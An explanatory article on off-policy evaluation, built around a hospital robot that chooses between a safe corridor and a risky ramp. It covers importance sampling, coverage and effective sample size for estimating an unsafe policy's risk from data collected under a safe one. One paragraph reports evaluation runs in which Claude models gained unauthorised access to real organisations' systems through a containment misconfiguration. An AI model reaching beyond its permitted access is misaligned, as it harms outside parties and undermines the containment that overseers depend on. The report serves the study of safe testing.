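# Evaluating a possibly unsafe policy with data from a safe one: off-policy evaluation, importance sampling and safe data collection

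## Why evaluate a policy without running it?

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one way of making decisions would perform, using records of what happened under a different one. The methods come mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, observes the results and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Medicine and public policy have the same problem. For example, a hospital may want to know how a new dosing rule would work when its charts only cover patients on the old rule.

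A common reason to evaluate a policy without running it is that running it could be dangerous. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) says that testing a new policy by running it may be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal. Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, call the ability to predict a policy's performance without using it crucial to the responsible use of reinforcement learning. When there is too little existing data, more has to be collected, and this can be done by running a policy that people already accept as safe.

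### A robot, a corridor and a ramp

A delivery robot carries medicine across a hospital. Its route has ten junctions, and at each of them the robot can take a slow corridor or a fast ramp. The ramp has no rail and passes above a lobby, so a fall may injure someone. Suppose that the corridor is harmless and that the robot falls on one ramp crossing in 1,000. (In a real case nobody would know that rate, which is the whole difficulty.)

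The *state* is what the robot can observe about its situation at a junction, such as its position and whether the floor is wet. The *action* is the choice of corridor or ramp. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. Each action earns a *reward*, a number for progress at the task, which here is 1 for crossing a junction by corridor and 2 for crossing it by ramp. An action may also incur a *cost*, a separate number for harm, which here is 1 for a fall. An *episode* is one run from the pharmacy, ending at the ward or with a fall. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of decisions in a run that reaches the ward, which here is ten.

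Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the *value* of a policy as the expected total reward of an episode. Without the discount that they apply to later rewards, which ten junctions hardly need, this is

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, with likelier episodes counting for more. The *expected cost* $C(\pi)$ is the same average with costs in place of rewards.

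The hospital is considering a policy that takes the ramp with probability 0.8 at every junction. This is the *target policy*, $\pi$, the possibly unsafe policy that the hospital wants to evaluate (called the "evaluation policy" in some papers). Its value is about 17.9 points, and about one episode in 125 ends in a fall. Under its present policy, the robot always takes the corridor, earns 10 points an episode and never falls. That policy is the *safe baseline*, $\pi_0$, a policy whose safety people already accept.

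The *data-collection policy*, $b$, is the policy that acts and produces the data. It is also called the behaviour policy or logging policy. It can be the baseline itself or a policy close to it, such as one that takes the ramp at one junction in twenty and so falls about once in 2,000 episodes. With old records, $b$ may be unknown. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) allows for this in its definition of the problem. Engineers who collect data on purpose know $b$ exactly, because they chose it.

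The assumption that a safe baseline exists can be justified. *DOPE* (2021), a paper on exploring under safety limits, assumes that the learner knows one policy whose expected cost is strictly below the permitted limit. If every policy that runs must respect the limit, the learner needs at least one such policy to start. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) argues that the assumption is reasonable in practice, since engineers can imitate expert demonstrations or train a policy until its cost drops below the threshold. Such training can itself cause harm unless it happens in a simulator. A policy already in use may also be unsafe. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Policies* (2020) deliberately allows for baselines that are heuristics designed without regard to safety constraints.

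A *safe subpolicy* is a safe baseline that is part of a larger agent, which can hand control to it. In *The Actor-Advisor* (2019), a robot drives on a table, and when it gets too close to the edge, a backup policy takes over and turns it until it no longer faces the drop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) uses a similar method to collect data, in which the backup policy acts whenever the main policy proposes an action that counts as unsafe.

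Handing control to the subpolicy protects the robot, but *SafeExplorer* (2026) points out that the training runs then follow a mixture of two policies, which biases learning methods that assume the main policy alone produced them. It also limits evaluation, because an episode in which the subpolicy took over at the edge does not show whether the target policy would have gone over.

### The dilemma

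The most direct way to find out what the target policy does is to run it. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) names clinical trials and autonomous driving as settings where this can be costly, dangerous or unethical. In the hospital, 1,000 episodes under the target policy would give a good estimate of its reward but would also produce about eight falls. If the policy proved too dangerous, we would find out too late to protect the people in the lobby.

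Running only the safe baseline avoids that harm. But the baseline never takes the ramp, so even a million of its episodes would contain no information on how often the robot falls there. A data-collection policy that occasionally takes the ramp provides some of that information with less risk than running the target policy. The analyst can then weight its episodes using *importance weights*, which count episodes more heavily if they are more typical of the target policy. However, keeping data collection safe makes the estimate less accurate.

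Tests can do harm even when the testers believe that nobody is exposed. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the AI company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during six evaluation runs. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open. Anthropic had run the models without their usual misuse safeguards to measure what they could do, which, it wrote, "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic was the second major laboratory to disclose such incidents in July, after OpenAI.

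### Three things called "safe"

Papers with "safe" in the title can be about different guarantees. Niekum's lecture slides, *Scaling Probabilistically Safe Learning to Robotics*, list five senses in which a learning agent can be safe, such as a car provably never crashing as long as some model holds, or a walking robot trying new gaits without falling over. His "safe off-policy evaluation" means computing a lower bound on a policy's expected performance that holds with high probability. An evaluation can be safe in this sense even if someone was hurt while the data was being collected.

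For the decision whether a new policy may run, three meanings matter most. One is that average reward is not far below the baseline's. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) asks for a policy that approximately improves on the baseline with high probability, which in symbols is

$$V(\pi) \ge V(\pi_0) - \zeta \quad \text{with probability at least } 1-\delta,$$

where $\zeta$ is a tolerated loss. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) proves a guarantee of the same form for every starting state.

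Many other papers call a policy safe if its expected cost stays under a limit, $C(\pi) \le d$. Wachi and colleagues count this among the most popular formulations, which they attribute to cost having the same mathematical structure as reward. The limit applies to the average cost over runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses this formulation, states explicitly that a single run may still cost more than $d$.

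In the strictest sense, a policy is safe if the probability that an episode ever reaches a catastrophic state is zero, or at most some very small number.

Suppose the hospital asks for a value of at least 9, an expected cost of at most 0.01, and falls in at most one episode in 10,000. Suppose also that scraping a wall has a cost of 0.002.

| Policy | Value | Expected cost | Chance of a fall per episode |
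|---|---|---|---|
| Safe baseline (always the corridor) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Target policy (ramp with probability 0.8) | 17.9 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Corridor, scraping the wall at every junction | 10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Never leaving the pharmacy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The target policy fails only on falls, the wall-scraping policy only on expected cost, and the parked robot only on value. So a policy can satisfy one kind of guarantee and still fail another. Including falls in the reward does not help much, because the hospital would have to deduct nearly 1,000 points per fall before the target policy's average dropped to the baseline's 10. And if the baseline ignores safety, matching its reward is not evidence that a policy avoids harm.

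A limit on expected cost can bound the chance of severe harm, but only if the limit is tight enough. Wachi and colleagues state that if each step in an unsafe state costs 1, the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. This holds because an episode with any unsafe step adds at least 1 to the count, and every other episode adds 0. A limit of 0.01 on the expected count thus keeps the probability of catastrophe at or below 0.01. To guarantee at most one in 10,000 this way, the hospital would have to lower the limit to 0.0001. If scrapes counted toward the same limit, one scrape per episode would add up to twenty times the limit.

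The reverse inequality does not hold. A robot that strays into an unsafe zone in 1% of its episodes, and stays there for fifty steps each time, has an expected count of 0.5 unsafe steps per episode. So does a robot that strays for a single step in half of its episodes. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the probability of a collision during an episode as a separate constraint. They note that a suitable choice of cost can imply this constraint, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

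Averaging over time similarly hides harm. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the probability of staying safe throughout a run with the average probability of being safe at each step, which is easier to optimise. It acknowledges that meeting the average condition is necessary but not sufficient for meeting the original one. For example, a robot that is safe at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, has only about a 37% chance of staying safe for 100 steps.

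The phrase "with high probability" can also be misread. In the guarantee about average reward, $\delta$ is the chance that the data lead the analyst to a wrong conclusion, not the chance that the robot hurts somebody. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* separates the two. It proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the randomness of learning, expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. A hospital could be 99.9% confident that fewer than one episode in 100 under the target policy includes a fall. Even if it is right, it could still see nearly three falls a week at fifty runs a day.

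### Origins in the safe-exploration agenda

AI safety researchers call this problem safe exploration. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists it among five practical research problems about accidents. A learning system has to try actions it does not understand well, and in the real world some of those actions can destroy the system or leave it unable to recover. The paper's example of the usual engineering fix is a robot helicopter with a hard-coded routine that overrides its policy whenever the helicopter gets too close to the ground. According to the paper, this works well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. An agent in charge of a power grid can fail in too many ways for designers to list.

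Several of the more general suggestions from Amodei and colleagues bear on evaluation. One is to use expert demonstrations to supply a baseline policy and limit how far exploration strays from it. Another, which they called trusted policy oversight, is to let the agent explore only where a model of the environment predicts that a trusted policy could recover. A flying agent could dive towards the ground, for example, as long as the trusted policy could pull out of the dive. They also suggest off-policy estimation, citing 2015 work by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, as a way to make only those policy updates that are good with high probability. They list trusted policies and off-policy estimation separately, but the two work well together because a trusted policy can supply the data for the estimate.

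The Future of Life Institute's *The Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research*, a map of the field from January 2017, kept this separation. It placed safe exploration under validation and trusted policy oversight under control, with cross-references between them. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) still cites the 2016 agenda. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), most theoretical results on safety cover only the final policy. Guarantees for the policies used during training are much harder to obtain and typically need extra assumptions, such as an environment that responds mildly to the agent's actions or a safe policy to start from.

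## How can data from one policy measure another?

A robot that rarely takes the ramp records more corridor crossings and fewer ramp crossings than the target policy would have produced. But each recorded ramp crossing is still a fair sample of what happens on the ramp. Importance sampling keeps the episodes and uses the importance weights to correct their proportions.

### A single decision

In a simpler version of the robot example, the route has one junction and the ramp is worse, so the robot falls on 1% of its ramp crossings. The data-collection policy $b$ takes the ramp with probability 0.05, and the target policy $\pi$ takes it with probability 0.5. The chance of a fall in one episode is then $q = 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$ under the data-collection policy and $p = 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.005$ under the target policy. The hospital wants to know $p$ but runs only $b$.

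The importance weight $w$ of an action is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the data-collection policy:

$$w(\text{ramp}) = \frac{0.5}{0.05} = 10, \qquad w(\text{corridor}) = \frac{0.5}{0.95} \approx 0.526.$$

Suppose the hospital runs 20,000 episodes and every outcome turns up exactly as often as its probability predicts.

| Outcome | Episodes recorded | Weight | Episodes after weighting |
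|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 19,000 | 0.526 | 10,000 |
| Ramp, no fall | 990 | 10 | 9,900 |
| Ramp, fall | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Ten falls in 20,000 episodes is a rate of 0.0005, which is $q$. After weighting, the ten falls count as 100, and 100 in 20,000 is 0.005, which is $p$. The same records also give the target policy's value. If an episode earns 1 point for taking the corridor, 2 for crossing the ramp and 0 for a fall, the unweighted average is 1.049 points and the weighted average is 1.49, which is what the target policy would earn. Running the target policy for 20,000 episodes would have caused about 100 falls instead of ten, but the hospital would also have had more falls to base its estimate on.

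To see why this works in general, write $X$ for any number recorded in the episode, such as 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. Its average under the target policy in state $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid s,a] = \sum_a b(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid s,a] = \mathbb{E}_b[wX].$$

The middle step multiplies and divides by $b(a \mid s)$, which changes nothing as long as $b(a \mid s)$ is not zero. The result is an average over episodes of the data-collection policy, so the analyst can estimate it by averaging $wX$ over the records. The analyst needs only the two policies' probabilities and the recorded outcomes, and does not need to know that the chance of a fall on the ramp is 1%.

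An estimator is *unbiased* if its expected value equals the true quantity for any number of samples. The weighted average is unbiased because each $wX$ has the right expected value. The estimate from one particular set of records can still be wrong. The hospital might see six falls or fifteen, and would then estimate $p$ at 0.003 or 0.0075.

The correction behind these weights is older than reinforcement learning. In 1952, Horvitz and Thompson showed how to estimate a population total from a survey that samples some people more often than others, by dividing each answer by the probability of sampling that person. The ramp's weight of 10 is this correction, $1/0.05 = 20$, times the target policy's probability of 0.5. Researchers running physics simulations had a similar idea, for which *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (2019) cites 1949 papers by Metropolis and Ulam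 and by Kahn and Harris. In 1953, Kahn and Marshall described importance sampling as one way to reduce the number of simulated samples needed. Researchers typically used it to study rare events, such as a particle getting through a thick shield. They made the event more common in the simulation than in reality, then used weights to scale it back down. A safe data-collection policy has to do the reverse, making falls rarer and weighting them up, which suits the method much less well. According to the 2019 paper, *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Precup, Sutton and Singh, 2000) was the first to introduce importance sampling to off-policy reinforcement learning.

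### From one decision to an episode

The probability of a whole episode depends on the environment as well as on the policy. The floor may be wet, the lift may be slow, and the robot's wheels may slip. Write $h$ for a complete record of states, actions and rewards. Its probability under the target policy is

$$P_\pi(h) = P(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(r_t, s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The first factor is the chance of starting in state $s_1$. Then, for each decision, comes the policy's probability of the action, followed by the environment's probability of the reward and next state. Under the data-collection policy the formula is the same except that $b$ replaces $\pi$. Dividing one by the other removes every factor that belongs to the environment:

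$$w(h) = \frac{P_\pi(h)}{P_b(h)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

So the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its decisions, and computing it doesn't require knowing how slippery the ramp is. If the robot passes three junctions and takes the ramp once and then the corridor twice, the weight is $10 \times 0.526 \times 0.526 \approx 2.77$.

The cancellation holds only if the environment's factors are the same in both formulas. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proves that it still holds when the environment has hidden features, provided that both policies choose their actions from the recorded observations alone. But if a nurse lets the robot use the ramp only when the floor looks dry, and the log does not mention the floor, the logged ramp crossings are safer than the ones the target policy would make, and the estimated risk is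 too low. The environment can also change after the data collection, for example if the hospital waxes the ramp. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, warn that their guarantees are only approximate when the real problem does not fit this kind of fixed model.

The proof that the weighted average is unbiased takes one line. With $G(h)$ for the total reward of the episode,

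$$\mathbb{E}_b[w(h)\,G(h)] = \sum_h P_b(h)\,\frac{P_\pi(h)}{P_b(h)}\,G(h) = \sum_h P_\pi(h)\,G(h) = V(\pi).$$

Putting total cost in place of total reward gives the expected cost $C(\pi)$, and putting 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise gives $p$. From $n$ recorded episodes, the estimate of the value is

$$\hat V_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(h_i)\,G(h_i).$$

This is *trajectory-wise* importance sampling, since each trajectory, or episode, gets a single weight.

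An example in Thomas's dissertation shows that an unbiased estimate can be far from the true value when it comes from a single episode. An agent walks across a small simulated grid for up to 100 steps, and returns lie between 0 and 1. The data come from a policy that moves at random, with an expected return of about 0.836, and the target is a better policy with an expected return of about 0.900. Over 500,000 episodes, the weighted returns averaged 0.900, which is correct to three decimal places. But about 70% of the individual weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68.3, though no real return can exceed 1. An analyst with only a handful of these episodes would usually get an estimate that was far too low, and occasionally one that was far too high. The spread of the weighted returns tends to grow as episodes get longer or the two policies differ more.

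### Weighting each reward by its own past

Trajectory-wise weighting does something odd. It multiplies the reward from the first junction by the ratios for all the later junctions, even though what the robot does at the ninth junction cannot change what happened at the first. Precup and colleagues proposed weighting each reward only by the decisions that came before it. Their version estimates the value of a given first action and so leaves out that action's ratio. For the value of a whole episode, which Thomas derives, the ratio for the first action goes in as well:

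$$\hat V_{\text{PD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t}\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_{i,k} \mid s_{i,k})}{b(a_{i,k} \mid s_{i,k})}.$$

This is *per-decision* importance sampling. Leaving out the later ratios is legitimate because each of them has an average of exactly 1, whatever has happened so far:

$$\sum_a b(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)} = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 1.$$

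At the robot's junction, the average ratio is $0.05 \times 10 + 0.95 \times 0.526 = 1$. The ratios for decisions made after the reward $r_t$ multiply it by a random number that averages 1, so they add noise without changing the expected value. The ratio for the action at time $t$ has to stay, because that action helped produce the reward.

Two episodes with three junctions each show the difference. In one the robot takes the ramp first and then the corridor twice, and in the other it takes the corridor twice and then the ramp. Nobody falls, so each episode earns 4 points. Both have the trajectory weight 2.77, and the trajectory-wise form credits each of them with $4 \times 2.77 \approx 11.1$ points. The per-decision form credits the first with

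$$2 \times 10 + 1 \times 5.26 + 1 \times 2.77 \approx 28.0$$

and the second with

$$1 \times 0.526 + 1 \times 0.277 + 2 \times 2.77 \approx 6.3.$$

Single episodes can evidently move in either direction, and only the averages over many episodes agree.

*Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) describes importance sampling as prone to large variance, which the per-decision form is meant to reduce. It did so on Thomas's grid, where the same 500,000 episodes again gave an average of 0.900, but the individual estimates ranged only from about 0.8 to 1.6. Precup and colleagues got more mixed results on 100 randomly generated problems with two actions in each state and a target policy that chose the first action 80% of the time. Per-decision weighting was relatively efficient in the long run when the data came from a policy that chose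 each action half the time, but relatively slow when the data came from a policy that chose the second action 80% of the time.

Thomas points out that the two forms are identical when every reward except the last is zero. This applies to falls in the hospital, because a fall ends the episode and its cost always arrives with the last recorded decision. Per-decision weighting can sharpen the estimate of how many points the robot earns or how often it scrapes a wall, but not the estimate of how often it falls.

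### Coverage

All of these derivations divide by $b(a \mid s)$, so they need it to be positive wherever it matters. The usual condition is *coverage*: for every state $s$ that the target policy can reach, and every action $a$,

$$b(a \mid s) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s) = 0.$$

The data-collection policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy might take. The robot's data can also include actions that the target policy never takes, which get a weight of zero. Precup and colleagues went beyond coverage and required the data-collection policy to give every action in every state a nonzero chance, which is convenient if the analyst later wants to evaluate other target policies from the same data.

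If coverage fails, one might expect a division by zero and an error message. Neither occurs, because the missing action never appears in the log and so nobody ever computes its weight. The sum quietly runs over the remaining actions:

$$\mathbb{E}_b[wX] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[X] - \sum_{a:\,b(a \mid s)=0} \pi(a \mid s)\,\mathbb{E}[X \mid s,a].$$

Each missing action contributes zero to the estimate, as if it had no good or bad consequences. If the hospital in the single-junction example collects its data with the baseline that always takes the corridor, every episode has the weight $0.5/1 = 0.5$ and a cost of 0, so the estimated chance of a fall is exactly 0, while the true value is 0.005. More data will not help, and because every episode gives the same result, an analyst who judges reliability by spread would find the estimate very convincing.

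Thomas proves that, when returns are never negative, missing coverage can only lower the expected estimate. This is tolerable when the returns measure reward. At the junction, the estimate for the target policy is 0.5 points instead of 1.49, and a hospital that relies on it will be too pessimistic. As Thomas observes, a lower bound on performance therefore remains valid without coverage. But when the returns measure harm, the same theorem means that the estimated harm is too low, which is dangerous. I would rely on the theorem for reassurance about missing coverage only when measuring reward.

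Averaging the weights is one way to check coverage. If the data covers the target policy's actions, the expected average is 1. Otherwise, it is the probability that the target policy takes only actions that the data could contain. For the always-corridor baseline the average is 0.5, which clearly shows that coverage is missing. But if the target policy takes the missing action only once in 1,000 decisions, the average at a single junction is 0.999, and noise would hide the difference from 1. Engineers who designed both policies can check coverage more reliably by comparing the policies' action probabilities before running either one.

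Even when coverage holds, an important episode can be too rare to appear in the data. In another of Thomas's grid experiments, one episode had a probability of about 0.5 under the target policy and about $1.4 \times 10^{-47}$ under the data-collection policy. It accounted for more than half of the target policy's expected return but never appeared in the data. The estimator was still unbiased, because its expected value includes the enormous weight this episode would have received if it had appeared. Without that episode, every estimate computed from the data was far too low.

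### When an action can be left out

Full coverage asks for more than an unbiased estimate needs. The error in the formula above is a sum over missing actions, and a missing action adds nothing to it if its average outcome is zero. Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, use this to widen the choice of data-collection policies. For one decision, their condition is

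$$b(a \mid s) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s)\,r(s,a) = 0,$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The data-collection policy may skip an action if the target policy never takes it or if it earns nothing.

In a longer episode, an action may earn no immediate reward but lead to rewards later. Chen and colleagues therefore replace $r(s,a)$ with $q_{\pi,t}(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking the action at time $t$ and following the target policy from then on. Their proof is for the per-decision form. It would not hold for the trajectory-wise form, because skipping an action at the third junction lowers the average ratio there below 1, and trajectory-wise weighting would also apply that ratio to the rewards from the first two junctions.

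The condition concerns reward, and an estimate of harm needs its own. Imagine that the robot can also reverse down the ramp, which earns no points but sometimes ends in a fall. A data-collection policy that never reverses satisfies the condition of Chen and colleagues at a single junction, and the estimate of reward is correct. An estimate of falls from the same data would leave out every fall that the target policy has while reversing. In their method, cost only limits what the data-collection policy may do, so the gap does not arise there. For harm, the matching condition is

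$$b(a \mid s) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(a \mid s)\,q^{c}_{\pi,t}(s,a) = 0,$$

with $q^{c}_{\pi,t}$ for the expected total cost from that action onwards. Since costs are never negative, the hospital may skip an action only if it can never lead to harm under the target policy. At a single junction that lets the robot skip the corridor, which was safe to sample anyway, but not the ramp. On a longer route the robot may skip the corridor only at the last junction, because after an earlier corridor crossing the target policy can still fall on a later ramp. There is also something circular about using the condition, because it requires knowing in advance that an action is harmless, and finding that out may be the purpose of the evaluation.

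### Why the safe policy must randomise and keep records

To provide coverage, a data-collection policy has to make some of its choices at random. If the robot takes the ramp at random one time in twenty, the log contains both actions in the same kind of situation. The log also has to include the probability of the action taken, because it is the denominator of the weight. Precup and colleagues note that their importance-sampling methods need a known data-collection policy with explicit action probabilities. Thomas and colleagues label every episode with the policy that generated it, which also lets them pool data from several policies, using the appropriate denominator for each episode.

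Errors in the logged probabilities cause errors in the estimate. Suppose the robot takes the ramp with probability 0.05, but a configuration error makes the software record 0.10. The ramp's weight falls from 10 to 5, and the estimated chance of a fall drops from 0.005 to 0.0025. If nobody recorded the probabilities, analysts can try to estimate them from the data, but this introduces other errors.

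When a safe subpolicy can override the main policy, the log should record the probability of the action the robot carried out, accounting for any override. If the main policy picks the ramp with probability 0.10 and the subpolicy blocks half of those choices at random, then $b(\text{ramp} \mid s)$ is 0.05. If the subpolicy blocks the ramp whenever the floor is wet, then $b(\text{ramp} \mid \text{wet})$ is 0, and the data cannot measure what the target policy would do on a wet ramp, however often the main policy picked it.

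The extreme case is a deterministic baseline, which always takes the same action in a given state. Every denominator is 1, so the weight of an episode is the probability that the target policy would have made all the same choices. With ten junctions, a baseline that always takes the corridor and a target policy that takes the ramp half the time, this weight is $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. The baseline earns 10 points an episode, so the trajectory-wise estimate of the target policy's value is about 0.01 points, when the true value is about 14.6. The estimate is a valid lower bound, but it is too low to be useful. If the target policy is also deterministic, an episode has a weight of 1 when the two policies agree at every decision and 0 otherwise. The hospital can therefore use data from its present robot to evaluate another policy that keeps to the corridor, but not one that ever takes the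 ramp.

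## How fast does the estimate lose precision as the two policies diverge?

Coverage makes the weighted average correct in expectation, even when the two policies have little in common, but the error of a single estimate depends on how unequal the weights are. If a few episodes each count as thousands and the rest count for almost nothing, the data contain much less information than the same number of equally weighted episodes would.

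### The mean squared weight

Suppose the hospital records $n$ independent episodes, and $X$ is again any outcome it cares about. The variance of the weighted average is the variance of a single $wX$, divided by $n$:

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i X_i\right) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\mathbb{E}_b[w^2X^2] - \mathbb{E}_\pi[X]^2\right).$$

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, take this formula as their starting point. Only the term with $w^2$ can blow up. If $X$ always lies between $-M$ and $M$, the variance is at most $M^2\,\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]/n$, so what matters is the *mean squared weight*, $\mathbb{E}_b[w^2]$. For a single decision it is

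$$\mathbb{E}_b[w^2] = \sum_a b(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{b(a \mid s)}\right)^2 = \sum_a \frac{\pi(a \mid s)^2}{b(a \mid s)}.$$

At the single junction, the data-collection policy takes the ramp with probability 0.05 and the target policy takes it with probability 0.5. The mean squared importance weight under the data-collection policy is therefore $0.25/0.05 + 0.25/0.95 \approx 5.26$, of which the ramp contributes 5.

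The *effective sample size* is $n$ divided by the mean squared weight. For the hospital's 20,000 episodes, it is about 3,800. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) explains that this is roughly the number of samples from the target policy that would give the same variance as the weighted data, if the analyst divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$.

This is a rule of thumb, because it ignores what the hospital is measuring. Falls happen only on the ramp, where every weight is 10. The 20,000 episodes contain ten falls, as many as the target policy would produce in 2,000 episodes, so the effective sample size for falls is closer to 2,000. For points estimated with the plain average, the effective sample size is only about 290, because noise in the weights multiplies the whole reward, including the point the robot would earn by either route.

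### Ten decisions

Now let the route have ten junctions, with the same two probabilities at each and independent choices. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the falls that would end some episodes early. The weight is a product of ten independent ratios, so its mean square is the product of ten mean squares:

$$\mathbb{E}_b[w^2] = 5.26^{10} \approx 16 \text{ million}.$$

The 20,000 episodes now have an effective sample size of about 0.001. To bring the standard error of the average weight down to 0.1, the hospital would need 1.6 billion episodes, which would take nearly 90,000 years to collect at fifty a day.

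The weight depends only on how many times the robot took the ramp, so a table can show every case.

| Ramp crossings | Weight | Share of recorded episodes | Share of the target policy's episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0016 | 59.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.031 | 31.5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| 3 | 11 | 1.0% | 11.7% |
| 4 | 213 | 0.096% | 20.5% |
| 5 | 4,039 | 0.006% | 24.6% |
| 6 or more | 77,000 or more | 0.0003% | 37.7% |

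The last column, the target policy's share of episodes, is each row's weight times its share of the recorded episodes, so it also shows how much each row contributes to the average weight of 1. A typical weight is far smaller than 1. Three in five recorded episodes have a weight of 0.0016, and the geometric mean is about 0.007. Episodes with five or more ramp crossings account for 62% of the average but occur only about once in every 16,000 of the robot's runs.

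### Why the data look better than they are

If the hospital collects 1,000 episodes, there is a more than one-in-three chance that none of them has more than three ramp crossings. The average weight is then about 0.17, and the target policy's estimated value is about 2.2 points, compared with a true value (still without falls) of 15.

The true standard error of the estimate is about 2,500 points, but nearly all of it comes from episodes that are missing from the data. An analyst would normally compute the standard error from that same data and get about 0.5 points, which would make the target policy look almost certain to earn less than 4 points. The effective sample size is also misleading when computed from the recorded weights. The usual formula, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, gives about 22 here, but the true figure is 0.00006. The average weight is a better warning in this case, because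 it is 0.17, far from its expected value of 1.

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that this is a general problem with the estimated variance. They prove that for any tolerance there is a sample size, depending only on the tolerance, by which the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it, however different the two distributions are. The real error can take arbitrarily long to shrink, so a small estimated variance is not a valid sign that the error is small. The theorem is a proof of principle, because for a tolerance of 0.1 the guaranteed sample size is about $10^{303}$, but their simulation shows the same failure at ordinary sample sizes. The simulation used 100 independent yes-or-no choices, with a 50% chance of yes in the sampling distribution and 70% in the target. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million samples, and comparison with the known answer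 showed that it was misleading.

They suggest dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights. If this fraction, averaged over repeated data sets, is below a threshold such as 0.01, the sample is probably large enough. The fraction is about 0.065 in the data set above, and a single episode with four ramp crossings would raise it to about 0.55. Both values are well above 0.01, so the hospital would know to distrust the estimate with or without that episode.

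Chatterjee and Diaconis also give an example where their own test fails. A very large number of outcomes are equally likely under the policy that collected the data, and the target policy puts just over half of its probability on one of them. Every other outcome has a weight of one half. Until that one outcome turns up, all the recorded weights are equal and the largest is a tiny fraction of the total, yet the data are missing the outcome that the target policy produces more than half the time. I find this the more worrying case for safety, because evaluating a policy whose risk lies in one unusual sequence of actions could produce weights like these.

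### Two ways to measure the distance between policies

The mean squared weight is itself a measure of how far apart the policies are. Its logarithm is the *Rényi divergence of order 2*:

$$D_2(\pi \,\|\, b) = \ln \mathbb{E}_b[w^2].$$

The divergence $D_2$ is zero when the policies are identical. The weights have variance $e^{D_2} - 1$, a result that *Reward-Free Policy Space Compression for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Cortes and colleagues (2010). The divergence adds up over independent decisions, so the robot's 1.66 per junction becomes 16.6 over ten junctions. According to *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020), a sample much larger than $e^{D_2}$ guarantees accurate estimates of any bounded quantity.

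It is often more than enough. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is the average logarithm of the weight when the target policy produces the episodes:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\ln w].$$

Chatterjee and Diaconis show that the required sample size is roughly $e^{D_{\text{KL}}}$. More exactly, let $s$ be the typical spread of $\ln w$ around its mean under the target policy. A sample of about $e^{D_{\text{KL}} + O(s)}$ is enough for a small average absolute error, where $O(s)$ is a modest multiple of $s$. With fewer than about $e^{D_{\text{KL}} - O(s)}$ samples, the estimate has a substantial chance of being badly wrong for at least one outcome. Their proof uses the outcome $X = 1$, for which the estimate is the average weight.

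One of their examples is a series of independent yes-or-no choices, which is the robot's situation. The divergence is $0.5 \ln 10 + 0.5 \ln 0.526 \approx 0.83$ at each junction and 8.3 over ten junctions, which corresponds to $e^{8.3} \approx 4{,}000$ episodes.

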